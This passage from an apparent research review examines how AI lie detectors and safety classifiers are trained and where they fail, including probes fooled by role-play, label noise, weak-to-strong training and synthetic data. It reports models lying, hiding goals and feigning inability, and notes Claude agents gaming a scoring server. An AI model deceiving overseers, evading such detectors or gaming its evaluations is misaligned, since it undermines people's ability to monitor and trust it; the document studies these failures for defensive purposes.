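They suspected that the probe partly detects disobedience. To check, they gave the model sums to do, told it to put the answer in square brackets, and compared the probe's scores for correct answers in round brackets and wrong answers in square ones. The probe's AUROC was 0.17, which means that in 83% of comparisons it rated the correct but disobedient answer as more deceptive. Natarajan and colleagues found a similar but more natural case. They told Gemma to act as a Boeing spokesperson and play down bad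 news, then asked whether the company had known about a software fault before two of its aircraft crashed. The probe flagged the truthful answer as deceptive. They suggest that it may treat honesty as deceptive when the role requires lying.

The score of 0.12 comes from cases in which a model claims not to know something it has been shown to know. Of the 139 lies by Llama in this set, 125 are denials of knowledge, while the honest replies include many admissions of knowledge. Checking only whether a reply denies knowledge would give an AUROC of 0.916. In *Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026), a probe trained on half of this set scored about 0.95 on the other half for a Mistral model, compared with about 0.14 for a standard probe trained on other lies. Much of that 0.95 may come from the wording of the replies. The result also depends on which layer the probe uses. Al Zami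 and colleagues found that a probe trained the same way at Llama's middle layer ranked these lies well, though it flagged none of them at the usual threshold.

The probe also does poorly on models fine-tuned to lie. At its chosen threshold, its median balanced accuracy (the average of the shares of lies and honest replies that it gets right) fell from 0.85 on prompted lies to 0.52 on fine-tuned ones. The kind of lie must be part of the problem, because the probe was also at chance when Cooney and colleagues only prompted an ordinary model to hide what it knew about the user's gender. A different probe, which reads the model's answer to the question "did you lie?", did well on the prompted secret and much worse on the fine-tuned one, so fine-tuning seems to matter for that probe.

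### Does it help if the model writes its own examples?

The way people produce the examples affects how well a probe works. Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes with different instructions, facts, layers and ways of choosing tokens. The wording of the honest and dishonest instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in the probes' scores, while the choice of facts explained 2.5%. They think this suggests that the probes detect an intent to deceive rather than particular content, but the probes may instead detect the specific performance that the instruction asks for. Choosing the best instruction for each test set raised the average AUROC from 0.69 to 0.80, but the researchers made that choice after seeing the results. The best single instruction reached only 0.72.

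Kirch and others tested probes for eight kinds of behaviour and found that probes perform worse when they are trained on text the model did not write. Changing the subject matter between training and use also reduced performance, most of all for deception probes. A team that wants to detect false reports about software work should therefore be wary of training on transcripts the model did not write, or on lies about geography.

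But on-policy examples don't remove the difficulty. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) collected about 200,000 labelled examples, mostly of models' own lies and honest replies, in 12 settings that included flattery, sandbagging and false explanations of an answer. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to report whether they had lied. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lie in the training data but levelled off at 0.70 to 0.75 on new kinds, and combining more kinds in training didn't help. A detector trained on one sort of feigned inability did detect deliberately bad chess moves, but detectors trained on factual lies did not detect role-play. The surface similarity of two settings predicted transfer better than the researchers' categories of lie.

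### Failing and being impossible to test

These results support the claim that detectors trained on staged examples often fail on other lies. Smith and colleagues make the separate claim that nobody can yet tell whether such a detector would catch strategic deception. Their argument also gives reasons to distrust many of the labels used in the tests, and the test results are only as reliable as those labels.

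Hopkins and colleagues have this problem in their own results. When they had GPT-5 check their labels, about a quarter changed. They also suggest that a model playing a company's press officer may hold different beliefs in that role. If so, some of the statements they counted as lies were sincere, and the detector learned to spot a change of context.

Wrong labels can make even a perfect detector look mediocre. Suppose that a share $a$ of the replies labelled as lies are honest, and a share $b$ of those labelled honest are lies. A detector that always ranks real lies above honest replies, and has no preference otherwise, will get an AUROC of

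$$1 - \frac{a+b}{2}.$$

Cooney and colleagues used a model to audit one part of Liars' Bench, in which models answer dangerous multiple-choice questions. The auditor disputed 34% of the "lie" labels and 13% of the "honest" ones. If every disputed label were wrong, a perfect detector would score 0.77. The true limit may be higher, because the auditor checked the answer key, and a model can lie about a question even when the key is wrong.

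But label errors can't explain everything in the table. They pull a good detector's score towards 0.5, and would push it below that only if $a + b$ were more than 1. Scores of 0.12 and 0.374 therefore suggest that the probe was tracking something negatively correlated with the target. Some of the failures also involve no doubtful label, since a correct sum in the wrong brackets is not a lie by anybody's definition. So the first claim holds for this probe on several kinds of reply.

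The probe might still detect a model that was strategically hiding a goal. Such a model could produce a stronger signal than a character in a play, or no signal that resembles the training examples. The high scores on the original tests don't settle the question either.

How much this matters depends on what people want from the detector. Cooney and colleagues distinguish a weak hope, that lie detectors will be one of several useful tools for auditing models, from a strong hope, that they will support statements such as "this model has no hidden goal, with 95% confidence". A detector that often flags something suspicious can fulfill the weak hope even if nobody knows exactly what it responds to. Fulfilling the strong hope requires the real examples that are missing, and so does deciding to halt a model's release because a probe has fired.

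### Simple examples that carried over

Staged examples can work better when their makers consider what else differs between the two classes. Von Klinski and colleagues trained a new probe on elementary facts about cities, Spanish words and chemical symbols. For some questions, they told the model always to answer wrongly, then supplied both the right and the wrong answer. The wrong answer now followed the instruction, so the probe could not use obedience as a sign of truth. When tested on true and false answers that followed the same character's prompt, the new probe scored 0.976 on Llama, while the earlier one scored 0.438. The new probe also scored at least 0.90 on two other models.

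None of those training examples was a spontaneous lie, but the probe still recognised falsehoods from astrologers and conspiracy theorists. This is good evidence that simple cases can generalise. However, von Klinski and colleagues count any statement that contradicts the usual assistant's beliefs as a lie, even when the model is playing a role, because a false statement can harm a user whatever the reason for it. Their probe therefore succeeds at detecting known falsehoods, which is the first workaround. They also expect that there are other misleading features they haven't found.

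Al Zami and colleagues controlled the wording even more tightly. They used 60 questions whose answers the model knew and 60 that nobody could answer, and followed both sets with the same denials of knowledge. They built a detector from the difference between the average activations for the two sets, then tested it on replies that all read "I do not know the answer." For Llama, 78 of these replies were lies and 112 were honest. The detector separated the lies from the honest replies on two of four models and narrowly on a third. A judge who read only the replies could not have done this, because they were identical. The training questions shared a template with the test questions, so the method may work less well elsewhere.

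Cooney and colleagues' results on 31 open models are also somewhat encouraging. All four of their detectors tended to do better on prompted lies as the models became more capable, though the researchers do not know whether this extends to fine-tuned lies.

### Games with known answers

Some games make it possible to verify when a player is lying. In *Among Us*, for example, some players are secretly impostors and have to persuade the others that they are not. The program that runs the game stores every player's role, so a denial can be checked against it without interpretation. A model playing the game also has to decide for itself when to lie and what to say, unlike a model instructed to recite a falsehood.

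*What We Learned at the FAR.AI Deception Workshop* (2026) describes a February 2026 meeting of about 25 researchers, where one group ranked some 30 ideas for evaluating lie detectors. The top choice was a contest in which one team trains a model to carry out a secret task and another team, which may question the model, tries to catch it. Social deception games also ranked high, and the group liked asking a suspect model about its motives and applying the detector to its answers. The group ranked simple transcripts of instructed lying near the bottom because it considered them too easy or too unrealistic.

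Games solve one part of the labelling problem by establishing that a statement was false and that the model had information showing this. But the rules of *Among Us* allow lying and players expect it, so an impostor's denial may be closer to a poker bluff than to the deception of a trusting user. The secret-task contest has a different weakness, because the model's behaviour comes from training and could be a reflex. A detector that did well in both games would be more convincing than one that had passed only a test of instructed lies, because bluffs and reflexes are unlikely to distort its results in the same way.

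## Can a model that already knows the concept correct for poor examples?

A large language model has already learned from an enormous amount of text, so a detector built on one probably represents the difference between a true report and a false one before it sees a flagged transcript. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) build on this idea in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, suggesting that a model that can write complicated code should also represent whether the code does what the user asked for. If so, its supervisors don't have to teach it that concept, only show it which concept they mean. Ten transcripts could be plenty for that, and a few wrong ones might not matter.

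But the model also represents many other concepts, and the examples may point to one of those. The argument works only if the intended concept fits the examples better than any of the others, after allowing for how strongly the model favours each concept to begin with.

### Two concepts competing for the same labels

In 2022, Xie and others analysed learning from examples in a prompt as Bayesian inference, in which each example makes some concepts more probable and others less. Real models may not work exactly like this, but the analysis shows which errors in the examples are dangerous.

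Suppose the team shows a model 20 labelled replies, ten with false completion claims and ten honest. The intended concept is "false completion claims", and a rival concept is "replies that reviewers flagged". Reviewers tend to flag replies that disappoint them and to overlook false claims about long documents. The two concepts agree on 16 of the replies but disagree on two honest replies that were disappointing and two replies with false claims about long documents.

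Let $k_I$ be the number of labels that contradict the intended concept, and $k_R$ the number that contradict the rival. If each label has a probability $\varepsilon$ of being a slip, whichever concept lies behind the labels, then

$$\frac{P(\text{intended} \mid \text{labels})}{P(\text{rival} \mid \text{labels})} = \frac{P(\text{intended})}{P(\text{rival})} \times \left(\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}\right)^{k_R - k_I}.$$

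With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, each extra contradiction divides a concept's odds by nine.

Now suppose that four of the 20 labels are wrong. If the errors are scattered, perhaps one falls on a disputed reply and three fall elsewhere. Those four labels then contradict the intended concept. The three errors elsewhere and the three correct labels on disputed replies contradict the rival, which makes six. The odds shift by a factor of 81 towards the intended concept.

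If the four errors come from the reviewers' habits instead, they are exactly the four disputed replies. Four labels still contradict the intended concept, but none contradicts the rival, so the odds shift by a factor of 6,561 towards the rival. A model that strongly favoured the intended concept at the start might withstand this. It could hardly withstand 200 replies with 40 such errors, whereas 200 replies with scattered errors would put the intended concept further ahead. (The model needs no idea of a reviewer for this to happen. "Replies that would annoy someone who never opened the log" fits the labels just as well.)

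### Wrong labels in a prompt

The easiest way to test this is to put labelled examples in a model's prompt, a method known as *in-context learning*. Early results were encouraging. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) gave six language models 16 examples at a time and replaced the correct labels with random ones. Average scores across 26 datasets, including hate speech detection, fell by only 0 to 5 points. Models usually scored higher even with examples whose labels were all wrong than with no examples.

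The examples helped mainly by showing the model the kind of task. When Min and colleagues replaced the example texts with unrelated ones, scores usually fell by 3 to 16 points. Using random English words as the labels lowered scores by 5 to 16 points when the models predicted the label directly from the text. The models apparently took the subject and the permitted answers from the prompt and relied on what they had already learned for the rest.

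A year later, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, reversed the labels, marking every positive film review in the prompt "negative" and vice versa. Small models mostly kept giving the ordinary answers. The accuracy of one large model, OpenAI's text-davinci-002, fell from 90.3% to 22.5%. A model that reversed every answer would have scored about 10%, so this one had largely adopted the reversed rule.

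The two findings are compatible. In a two-way task, random labels contradict the right rule and its reverse about equally often, so they provide no evidence against the rule a model already tends to follow, while reversed labels contradict the right rule every time. The models also differed. The largest one in Min and colleagues' tests was the original GPT-3, which Wei and colleagues count as small because reversed labels could lower its accuracy to chance but not below.

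Training mattered as well as size. Wei and colleagues found that *instruction tuning*, which trains a model to carry out written instructions, made Google's PaLM models less likely to follow reversed labels. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) showed that training models on examples with arbitrary symbols as labels restored the ability to follow reversed ones.

These models are now old, and results for small models remain mixed. In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025), small models given reversed sentiment labels matched them only 52% to 53% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing, so they had lost the correct rule without learning the reversed one. Yet *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) found that even models with 1.2 to 1.4 billion parameters could learn swapped labels on tasks such as sorting text into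 "hate", "neutral" and "non-hate".

Recent models can also abandon a strong expectation when the examples contradict it. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) asked models to count things in pictures that conflict with common knowledge. Without examples, the models often gave the correct count almost no probability, but 16 examples improved this greatly. This helps when the examples are right, but it also means that incorrect examples can lead a model to abandon a correct expectation.

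Bodner (2026), in *Rules of Thumb for Decision Models*, measured how much this lowers accuracy in current systems. A *decision model* is a commercial model that takes a text and a list of options and returns a probability for each option. For each new text, Bodner retrieved up to 20 of the most similar labelled texts and put them in the request. In one test, Bodner gave 30% of the stored texts the label of a similar category. In another, several of the examples in the request had wrong labels, either all the same or different. The table gives changes in accuracy, in percentage points.

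| | Jev 1.13 | Six other decision models, average | OpenAI's gpt-6-luna (chat model) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct examples, compared with no examples | +7.7 | +1.1 | +12.2 |
| 30% of stored labels wrong, compared with all correct | −7.0 | −12.6 | −11.7 |
| Wrong labels all naming one option, compared with different ones | −13.8 | −6.3 | −10.2 |

Four of the six other models ended up 7.5 to 27.9 points less accurate with the examples than without any. They followed the examples even though their existing knowledge gave better answers.

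The losses fit the Bayesian picture fairly well. Jev lost only 3.9 points when the 30% of wrong labels were scattered over all the categories, because such errors seldom support the same rival. Errors among similar categories lowered its score by 15.5 points when it was fairly unsure without examples, with a probability of 0.5 to 0.8 on its first choice, and by 5.3 points when that probability was above 0.8. But a simple formula that added Jev's initial preference to the evidence from the examples predicted only about half of the extra loss from wrong labels that all named one option. As the evidence for a single rival grew, Jev's answers shifted more steeply than the formula predicted.

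Wrong labels probably did more harm here than in Min and colleagues' tests because Bodner chose examples that closely resembled the new text. The label on a near copy is strong evidence about how to label the new text, so a wrong one is especially misleading. Bodner worked alone and chose which effects to study based on trials on Jev, so the exact sizes of the effects are uncertain. The finding that wrong stored labels do harm is more certain, because it held for all the decision models in the comparison and again on four private datasets that the models could not have seen in training.

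Correct labels don't guarantee that examples will help, either. The model Decider Flash classified 98.9% of a set of lease clauses correctly with no examples, but only 28.0% after seeing three correctly labelled ones. Bodner could not explain this. *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* (2026) reports a less extreme but still substantial drop in accuracy when the text of examples was altered and their labels remained valid, especially for smaller models and harder tasks.

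### Training on a weaker model's labels

Training can move a model further from what it already knows than a prompt can. In *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025), models did very poorly on reversed labels when they were only prompted, but learned them much better when fine-tuned. A developer who fine-tunes a detector on poor labels therefore has more reason to worry that it will learn the errors than one who puts the same labels in a prompt.

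Burns and colleagues, who were then at OpenAI, studied this by having a weak model supervise a strong one. They fine-tuned a small model on correct labels and had it label new examples, with the mistakes one would expect. They then fine-tuned a much larger model, the student, on those labels. For comparison, they trained another copy of the large model on correct labels. Their measure is the *performance gap recovered*:

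$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{weak supervisor}}{\text{strong model with correct labels} - \text{weak supervisor}}.$$

In one of their smaller experiments, an old image network called AlexNet labelled photographs with 56.6% accuracy. A student trained on its labels reached 64.2%, and the same student trained on correct labels reached 74.9%. The student trained on AlexNet's labels therefore recovered 7.6 of the 18.3 percentage points between AlexNet's accuracy and 74.9%, a PGR of 0.42. A student that only copied AlexNet would have had a PGR of 0.

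The main experiments used models from the GPT-4 family.

| Task | Performance gap recovered |
|---|---|
| 22 language tasks, such as judging sentiment or ethics | Above 0.2 even with very weak supervisors, and often above 0.5 for the largest students |
| Choosing the best move in chess puzzles | Near 0 with the weakest supervisors, and sometimes above 0.4 when the two models were closer in size |
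| Predicting which ChatGPT reply people preferred | Usually about 0.1, and almost never above 0.2 |

Students beating their supervisors at all is good evidence for the hopeful argument, because nothing in the training rewarded them for it. The results were poor on the third task, which is the closest to judging whether a chatbot's reply is acceptable. Burns and colleagues list the reason as an open question.

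They also added a training term that reinforced the student's confidence in its own answers, even when those answers contradicted the supervisor. With the weakest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. The term had little effect or did harm on some tasks, and also when the two models were close in size.

### Which errors does the student copy?

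In a further experiment, Burns and colleagues varied the kind of mistake the supervisor made but not its accuracy. They trained linear probes on a model's features for science questions. The supervisor's probe could use only some of the features and the student's could use all of them, so the student could reproduce every one of the supervisor's mistakes, and it ended up hardly better than the supervisor. When they flipped labels at random instead, the student became much more accurate than its labels.

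They then made copying as easy as possible by adding the supervisor's verdict to every question, in a sentence such as "I think this is correct. What do you think?" The student could now fit every training label simply by repeating the verdict. The average PGR fell from about 0.2 on the original tasks to 0.002. With the extra confidence term, it fell from about 0.8 to 0.046.

In the ordinary experiments, larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes than smaller students did. Burns and colleagues caution against relying on this result. Their students had never learned to imitate small language models, whereas large models learn from human writing and are likely to become very good at predicting human judgments. Paul Christiano and others had already warned in 2022 that a model trained on human labels might learn to predict what a person would say instead of what is true. For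 the team's detector, what a person would say corresponds to the rival concept "replies that reviewers flagged", which a more capable model may represent more accurately.

Later theory makes the distinction precise for simple students. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, consider a student that can represent only some patterns and learns the best fit to its supervisor's answers. Split the supervisor's average squared error into a part $E_{\text{in}}$ that the student can represent and a part $E_{\text{out}}$ that it cannot, and let $A$ be the error that the student would make even with correct labels. Then

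$$\text{supervisor's error} = E_{\text{in}} + E_{\text{out}}, \qquad \text{student's error} = E_{\text{in}} + A.$$

The student inherits the first part in full and filters out the second. In Li and Cai's example, $A$ is 2 and the supervisor's error is 5, made up of a large part of 4 and a small part of 1. If the student can represent only the small part, its error is 2 + 1 = 3, which is better than the supervisor's. If it can represent only the large part, its error is 2 + 4 = 6, which is worse, even though the supervisor is equally accurate in both cases.

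Li and Cai also prove that unlabelled data cannot always show whether learning from a supervisor will help or hurt the student. They construct two situations in which each supervisor and student makes the same predictions, but learning from the same supervisor helps the student in one situation and hurts it in the other. Someone has to supply correct labels to find out which situation applies.

The formula assumes unlimited data, and with less data, when training stops also matters. On the ChatGPT task, when the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell before it had seen all the training data once. On the language tasks, stopping at the best moment would have raised the PGR by about 15 percentage points, but Burns and colleagues could identify that moment only because they had the correct labels. Oh, Song and Yun (2025), in *From Linear to Nonlinear*,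 found a similar pattern in a mathematical model. With plentiful data, the student corrects wrong labels early, but training for too long can undo the benefit.

The most impressive recent score also depended on access to correct labels, which limits what one can conclude from it. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes a contest to improve weak-to-strong training on a pair of small Qwen models. Two researchers reached a PGR of 0.23 after seven days, and a group of Claude agents then reached 0.97 after five more. The agents could test their ideas on a server that scored them, which a team without correct labels could not provide. Anthropic reports that the agents sometimes gamed the scoring in unexpected ways. According to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*, the gain then vanished in production. The result shows that a strong model trained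 on weak labels can recover nearly all of the performance gap in one setting, but not that developers have a method they can apply to a new one.

### Taking the labels from the model itself

If the model already represents the concept, developers might do without human labels altogether. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, call their version of this *internal coherence maximization* (ICM). It looks for a set of labels that the model finds easy to predict from one another. The score of a labelled dataset $D$ is

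$$U(D) = \alpha \sum_i \log P(y_i \mid x_i, \text{all the other labelled examples}) - (\text{number of contradictions}),$$

where $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two parts. A contradiction might be two different answers to the same sum that both have the label "correct". Without this penalty, the search could get a high score by giving every example the same label.

The search begins with about eight examples with random labels. At each step it picks an example, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability given the other labeled examples, and resolves any contradictions. It keeps the change if the score improves, and sometimes even if it doesn't. It can return to earlier examples and correct their random starting labels. In one test, Wen and colleagues made all the starting labels wrong, and the final accuracy fell only moderately.

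They then fine-tuned Llama models on the labels the search produced. The last column shows accuracy with reference labels, except for the preference task, where it shows accuracy with the labels of individual human annotators.

| Task | Trained on ICM's labels | Trained on supplied labels |
|---|---|---|
| Spotting false answers based on common misconceptions | 90.9% | 92.0% |
| Checking solutions to school maths problems | 77.0% | 78.1% |
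| Choosing the more helpful and harmless reply | 68.0% | 65.5% |
| Telling whether a man or a woman wrote a blog post | 79.7% | 80.5% |

People scored only about 60% on the last task, so their labels would have been poor examples, and the model did better without them. Wen and colleagues also used the method to help train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, it matched one trained with Anthropic's human labels. It scored higher on chat and safety and lower on maths and code.

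Having few wrong labels explains only part of this success. When Wen and colleagues randomly corrupted correct labels until they were as accurate as ICM's, the models learned less from them than from ICM's labels. They suggest this is probably because ICM's labels agree better with the model's own understanding of the task. If so, the remaining errors occur mostly where that understanding differs from the intended one, and running the search on more data would repeat them. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) reaches a related theoretical conclusion, that methods of this kind succeed when what the model learned in pretraining approximates the truth well.

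Wen and colleagues showed this limit with a deliberately odd preference. They asked the model to choose the better of two poems, and defined the better one as the poem that mentions the sun. ICM did no better than guessing, because the model's concept of a good poem has nothing to do with the sun.

More ordinary features can also displace the intended concept. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested a range of related methods, including a relative of ICM that uses less compute. When the task was to judge whether political statements were factually correct, most methods sorted them by political leaning. When the task was to identify sexually explicit comments, nearly all the methods tracked toxicity at least as closely as explicitness. In maths problems, mentioning that a character agreed with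 one of two solutions lowered most methods' accuracy by more than 10 points, while changing the tense of a solution made little difference. The researchers attribute these results to the methods finding whichever feature is most prominent in the model, regardless of the prompt.

The study also tested the methods on sequences of computer commands, a few of which were malicious. When 99% or more of the training sequences were safe, no method that learned from them exceeded an AUROC of 0.75. Safety data is usually lopsided in this way. A probe trained on an unrelated easy task, comparing the sizes of numbers, reached 0.87 on the larger of two Llama models but only 0.67 on the smaller. The study used fairly old models and did not include fine-tuning, so newer systems may do better. But the study points out that people would most want these methods where they have no correct labels, and a failure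 there could go unnoticed.

### What a strong model could do with the ten transcripts

A strong model has a good chance of correcting for transcript 3, the true report that a disappointed user flagged, if that transcript is an isolated mistake and the prompt describes what the team is looking for. The model might also recognise false claims about document reviews, even though the transcripts contain none, because it already has the concept of a false claim. This is less certain, because the detector may not use a concept that the model has, as Checkervarty's probes for instruction failures suggest.

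The model is much less likely to guess a choice that the team made for its own reasons. For instance, the team's definition counts explicit false claims but not omissions, and a model could reasonably represent both as misleading. The team has to supply this distinction, just as it has to supply the preference for poems about the sun.

The model also can't be relied on to correct for the reviewers' habits, because those habits form a concept too, which fits the flags better than the intended target does. By the formula above, another hundred replies on which the two concepts agree would not change their relative odds, but one correctly labelled false claim about a document would shift the odds by a factor of nine towards the intended concept.

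## Which repair fits which flaw?

One correct label on a disputed case can be more useful than a hundred on undisputed cases. Paying experts to label disputed cases is therefore an obvious but expensive repair. Cheaper repairs use software to look for wrong labels, generate more examples from existing ones, or replace the examples with written rules.

### A few hundred labels from experts

Google uses language models to find advertisements that break its rules, such as clickbait. Krause and Chang (2025), in *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels*, describe how the company chooses which ads its experts should label. A language model given only a prompt, and perhaps a few examples, first sorts many ads into clickbait and benign. A program then groups similar ads within each class. Where a group labelled clickbait overlaps a group labelled benign, the model probably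 can't distinguish the two classes reliably, so the program sends the experts pairs of similar ads that the model labelled differently. Google fine-tunes the model on some of the experts' labels and tests it on the rest. The cycle repeats until the model's agreement with the experts stops improving.

Even the experts disagree about some ads, so Krause and Chang have no answer key and measure agreement instead. They use *Cohen's kappa*,

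$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the share of cases on which two raters agree and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0. The correction matters most when violations are rare. Two raters who each flag a random 5% of ads will agree on 90.5% of them, but their kappa is 0. If they agreed on 96%, it would be 0.58.

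Krause and Chang trained two small Gemini models on about 100,000 labels from crowd workers. They then trained the same models on expert labels instead, using about 400 for an easier task and 250 for a harder one.

| Agreement with the experts (kappa) | Easier task | Harder task |
|---|---|---|
| Other experts | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Crowd workers | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| Larger model (3.25 billion parameters), crowd labels | 0.36 | 0.23 |
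| Larger model, expert labels | 0.56 | 0.38 |
| Smaller model (1.8 billion parameters), crowd labels | 0.24 | 0.13 |
| Smaller model, expert labels | 0.25 | 0.13 |

The larger model improved a lot. The smaller one gained almost nothing in agreement, perhaps because it was too small to learn the distinctions, but it did equally well with far fewer labels. These tests reduced the number of labels 250-fold to 400-fold. The 10,000-fold reduction in the title refers to Google's larger production models, for which Krause and Chang give no detailed results.

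The experiment also changed more than label quality. The expert sets concentrated on borderline cases and contained about 40% violations, compared with 5% in the crowd sets. The test cases came from the same selection process as the expert training cases, which probably favoured the models trained on the expert sets. Label quality still seems to matter, because Krause and Chang found that expert labels reliably beat crowd labels only when agreement among the experts, measured by kappa, was above 0.8. A team whose reviewers agree much less than this should probably work on its definition before it pays for more labels.

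For the team with the ten transcripts, this method would correct labels like the one on transcript 3 if the experts read the logs. It would also supply real cases to replace the retyped and staged ones. But it looks for disputed cases where the first model's own labels conflict. If that model labels every false claim about a document review as honest, those claims may have no neighbours with conflicting labels, and then the experts will never see them.

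### Letting software look for the wrong labels

Checking every label in a large collection by hand is slow. Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, developed a method that narrows the search. They train a classifier on the doubtful labels, using cross-validation so that it never scores an example it was trained on. For each class $j$, they calculate a threshold $t_j$, the average probability that the classifier gives to class $j$ among the examples labelled $j$. An example with a different label is a suspected error if its probability for class $j$ reaches $t_j$. The separate thresholds account for a classifier that is overconfident about one class.

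Like the threshold correction described earlier, the method assumes that the chance of a wrong label depends only on the true class, and therefore that every case in a class is equally likely to be mislabeled. Error rates can still differ between classes. Larson and Leach (2026), in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, reviewed all 400,000 labels in a collection of scanned documents from lawsuits against tobacco companies and found that about 10.5% were wrong, ranging from 1.5% of résumés to 31.3% of letters.

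This assumption fails when reviewers notice blunt violations but overlook subtle ones. In the earlier example, the detector trained on their flags gave blunt false claims a score of 0.9 and subtle ones 0.1, and the flagged replies averaged 0.84. Confident learning would use that average as its threshold, so it would find the six blunt claims that the reviewers overlooked and none of the 36 subtle ones. It could even list the four correctly flagged subtle claims as errors, which would happen if the detector gave the unflagged replies an average probability of being honest below 90%.

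A language model can look for errors without first learning from the doubtful labels. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024) used this approach on existing text datasets and found that 6% to 21% of the labels were wrong. When the models were more than 95% confident that a label was wrong, they were right in over two-thirds of cases. The labels flagged at that confidence are good ones to give to a human reviewer, but changing them all automatically could introduce nearly one new error for every two it fixed.

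Some developers let a model change the labels. *Protect* (2025) describes a "teacher" model that relabelled public safety datasets, changing some labels from safe to harmful and others from harmful to safe, because many of the original labels came from keywords and ignored context. The choice of teacher matters a lot, since on the same test items in *Safety-Flag*, one model flagged 85% of the benign content while another missed 54% of the harmful content. Relabelling with either could replace scattered errors with consistent ones, which are harder to remove.

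Another approach is to discard the examples that a classifier still fits badly after training. Researchers at Apple did this in *Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training*. They added a training term that spreads out the losses, so that suspicious examples form a separate cluster at the high end, and then removed that cluster. The classifier's F1 score, which combines recall with *precision* (the share of flags that are right), rose on all four test sets, including from 0.49 to 0.59 on ToxicChat. But a measure of ranking that does not depend on the threshold fell slightly on two of the four, including ToxicChat. On those two, the cleaning may have helped mainly by changing how readily the classifier flags text, which a developer can do by adjusting the threshold, without deleting any examples.

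Correcting every wrong label does not remove irrelevant features from the examples or reveal that models rely on them. In Larson and Leach's collection, 92% of the pages carry identification codes that lawyers stamped on them. A classifier given only features of these codes sorted the documents into 16 categories with 69% accuracy, and a leading model scored 11 points lower when the researchers removed the codes.

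### Growing a seed set

Developers can also add to the examples they have. In 2023, Ananth Balashankar and others studied how to detect violations of a new safety rule from a few examples that the developer could not choose. They added similar examples from older rules. Developers now often have a language model write the added examples.

If the team generates 100 variants of each of its ten transcripts, it will have 1,000 examples, of which 700 concern software tests, 900 have green ticks, 200 are staged and 100 carry the wrong label from transcript 3. It will still have none about document reviews. Every proportion will be the same as before, but the results of a statistical test that treats the examples as independent will look much more certain.

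The Apple researchers' seeds show how easily this can happen. They give two sample requests involving self-harm for a music service, one of which is explicit. The other asks for songs for "when everything feels pointless and empty", which many people in no danger might type. If that request is harmless, its close variants will teach a classifier to flag sad people. In one template, the researchers also instruct the model to make its requests literal, explicit and tactless, which favours blunt cases over subtle ones. They partly offset this by choosing some borderline seeds and varying the style afterwards.

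They then tried to get more difficult examples by rewarding the generator with the classifier's loss on the label attached to each example. The generator could easily increase this reward by writing examples that did not fit their labels, and it soon began producing unsafe text where it should have produced safe text, and the reverse. Training on examples from a generator without this reward had already lowered the classifier's F1 on ToxicChat from 0.69 to 0.57. The score stayed at 0.57 after one round with the reward and fell to 0.47 after a second.

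A mistake in one label can also be copied into another. To train a classifier that identifies types of jailbreak as well as unsafe prompts, *GLiGuard* (2026) gave every prompt already labelled "safe" the additional label "benign". Any attack wrongly labelled "safe" was therefore also wrongly labelled "benign".

At a larger scale, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, had a language model score web pages for harmfulness according to written instructions. They trained a classifier on 10,000 of the scored pages and used it to filter 600 billion tokens of training text. When they compared classifiers, they treated held-back scores from the same model as the correct answers, so a classifier that reproduced the model's consistent mistakes would have done well.

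A developer who has plenty of real unlabelled cases can use those instead of invented ones. Dinută, Sîrbu and Rebedea (2025), in *Semi-Supervised Learning for Large Language Models Safety and Content Moderation*, trained a classifier on 200 or 2,000 labelled prompts from WildGuard and treated the rest of the training set as unlabelled. The classifier predicted a label for each unlabelled prompt and, if its confidence was high enough, was trained to give a reworded version the same label. A language model reworded the prompts by replacing potentially harmful phrases with others that kept the intent. This should make the classifier rely less on particular phrases as shortcuts.

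The table gives F1 scores for the method that did best on WildGuard.

| Labelled prompts | WildGuard, labels only | WildGuard, with unlabelled prompts | OpenAI's moderation set, labels only | OpenAI's moderation set, with unlabelled prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.748 | 0.795 | 0.531 | 0.589 |
| 2,000 | 0.828 | 0.856 | 0.659 | 0.585 |
| About 77,000 | 0.870 | – | – | – |

With 2,000 labels, the classifier came close to matching one trained on 77,000 on test data from the same source, but it did worse on OpenAI's set. Dinută and colleagues suggest drawing the unlabelled prompts from more varied sources. Their labelled prompts were also a random sample of each class, which flagged outputs almost never are. Starting from mostly obvious violations could cause the same problem as retraining a detector on its own flags.

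### Rules in place of examples

A developer can avoid collecting seeds by describing the target in writing and having a language model generate examples from the description. Anthropic did this in *Constitutional Classifiers*, using a "constitution" that lists restricted topics, such as acquiring restricted chemicals, and permitted ones, such as high-school chemistry. A model without the usual refusals wrote requests and replies on each topic. Anthropic then translated, paraphrased and disguised the text, and trained one classifier for users' inputs and another for the protected model's outputs.

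The classifiers for chemical weapons blocked more than 95% of held-out jailbreak attempts, while the model's own training blocked 14%. The classifiers also raised refusals of real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and running costs by 23.7%.

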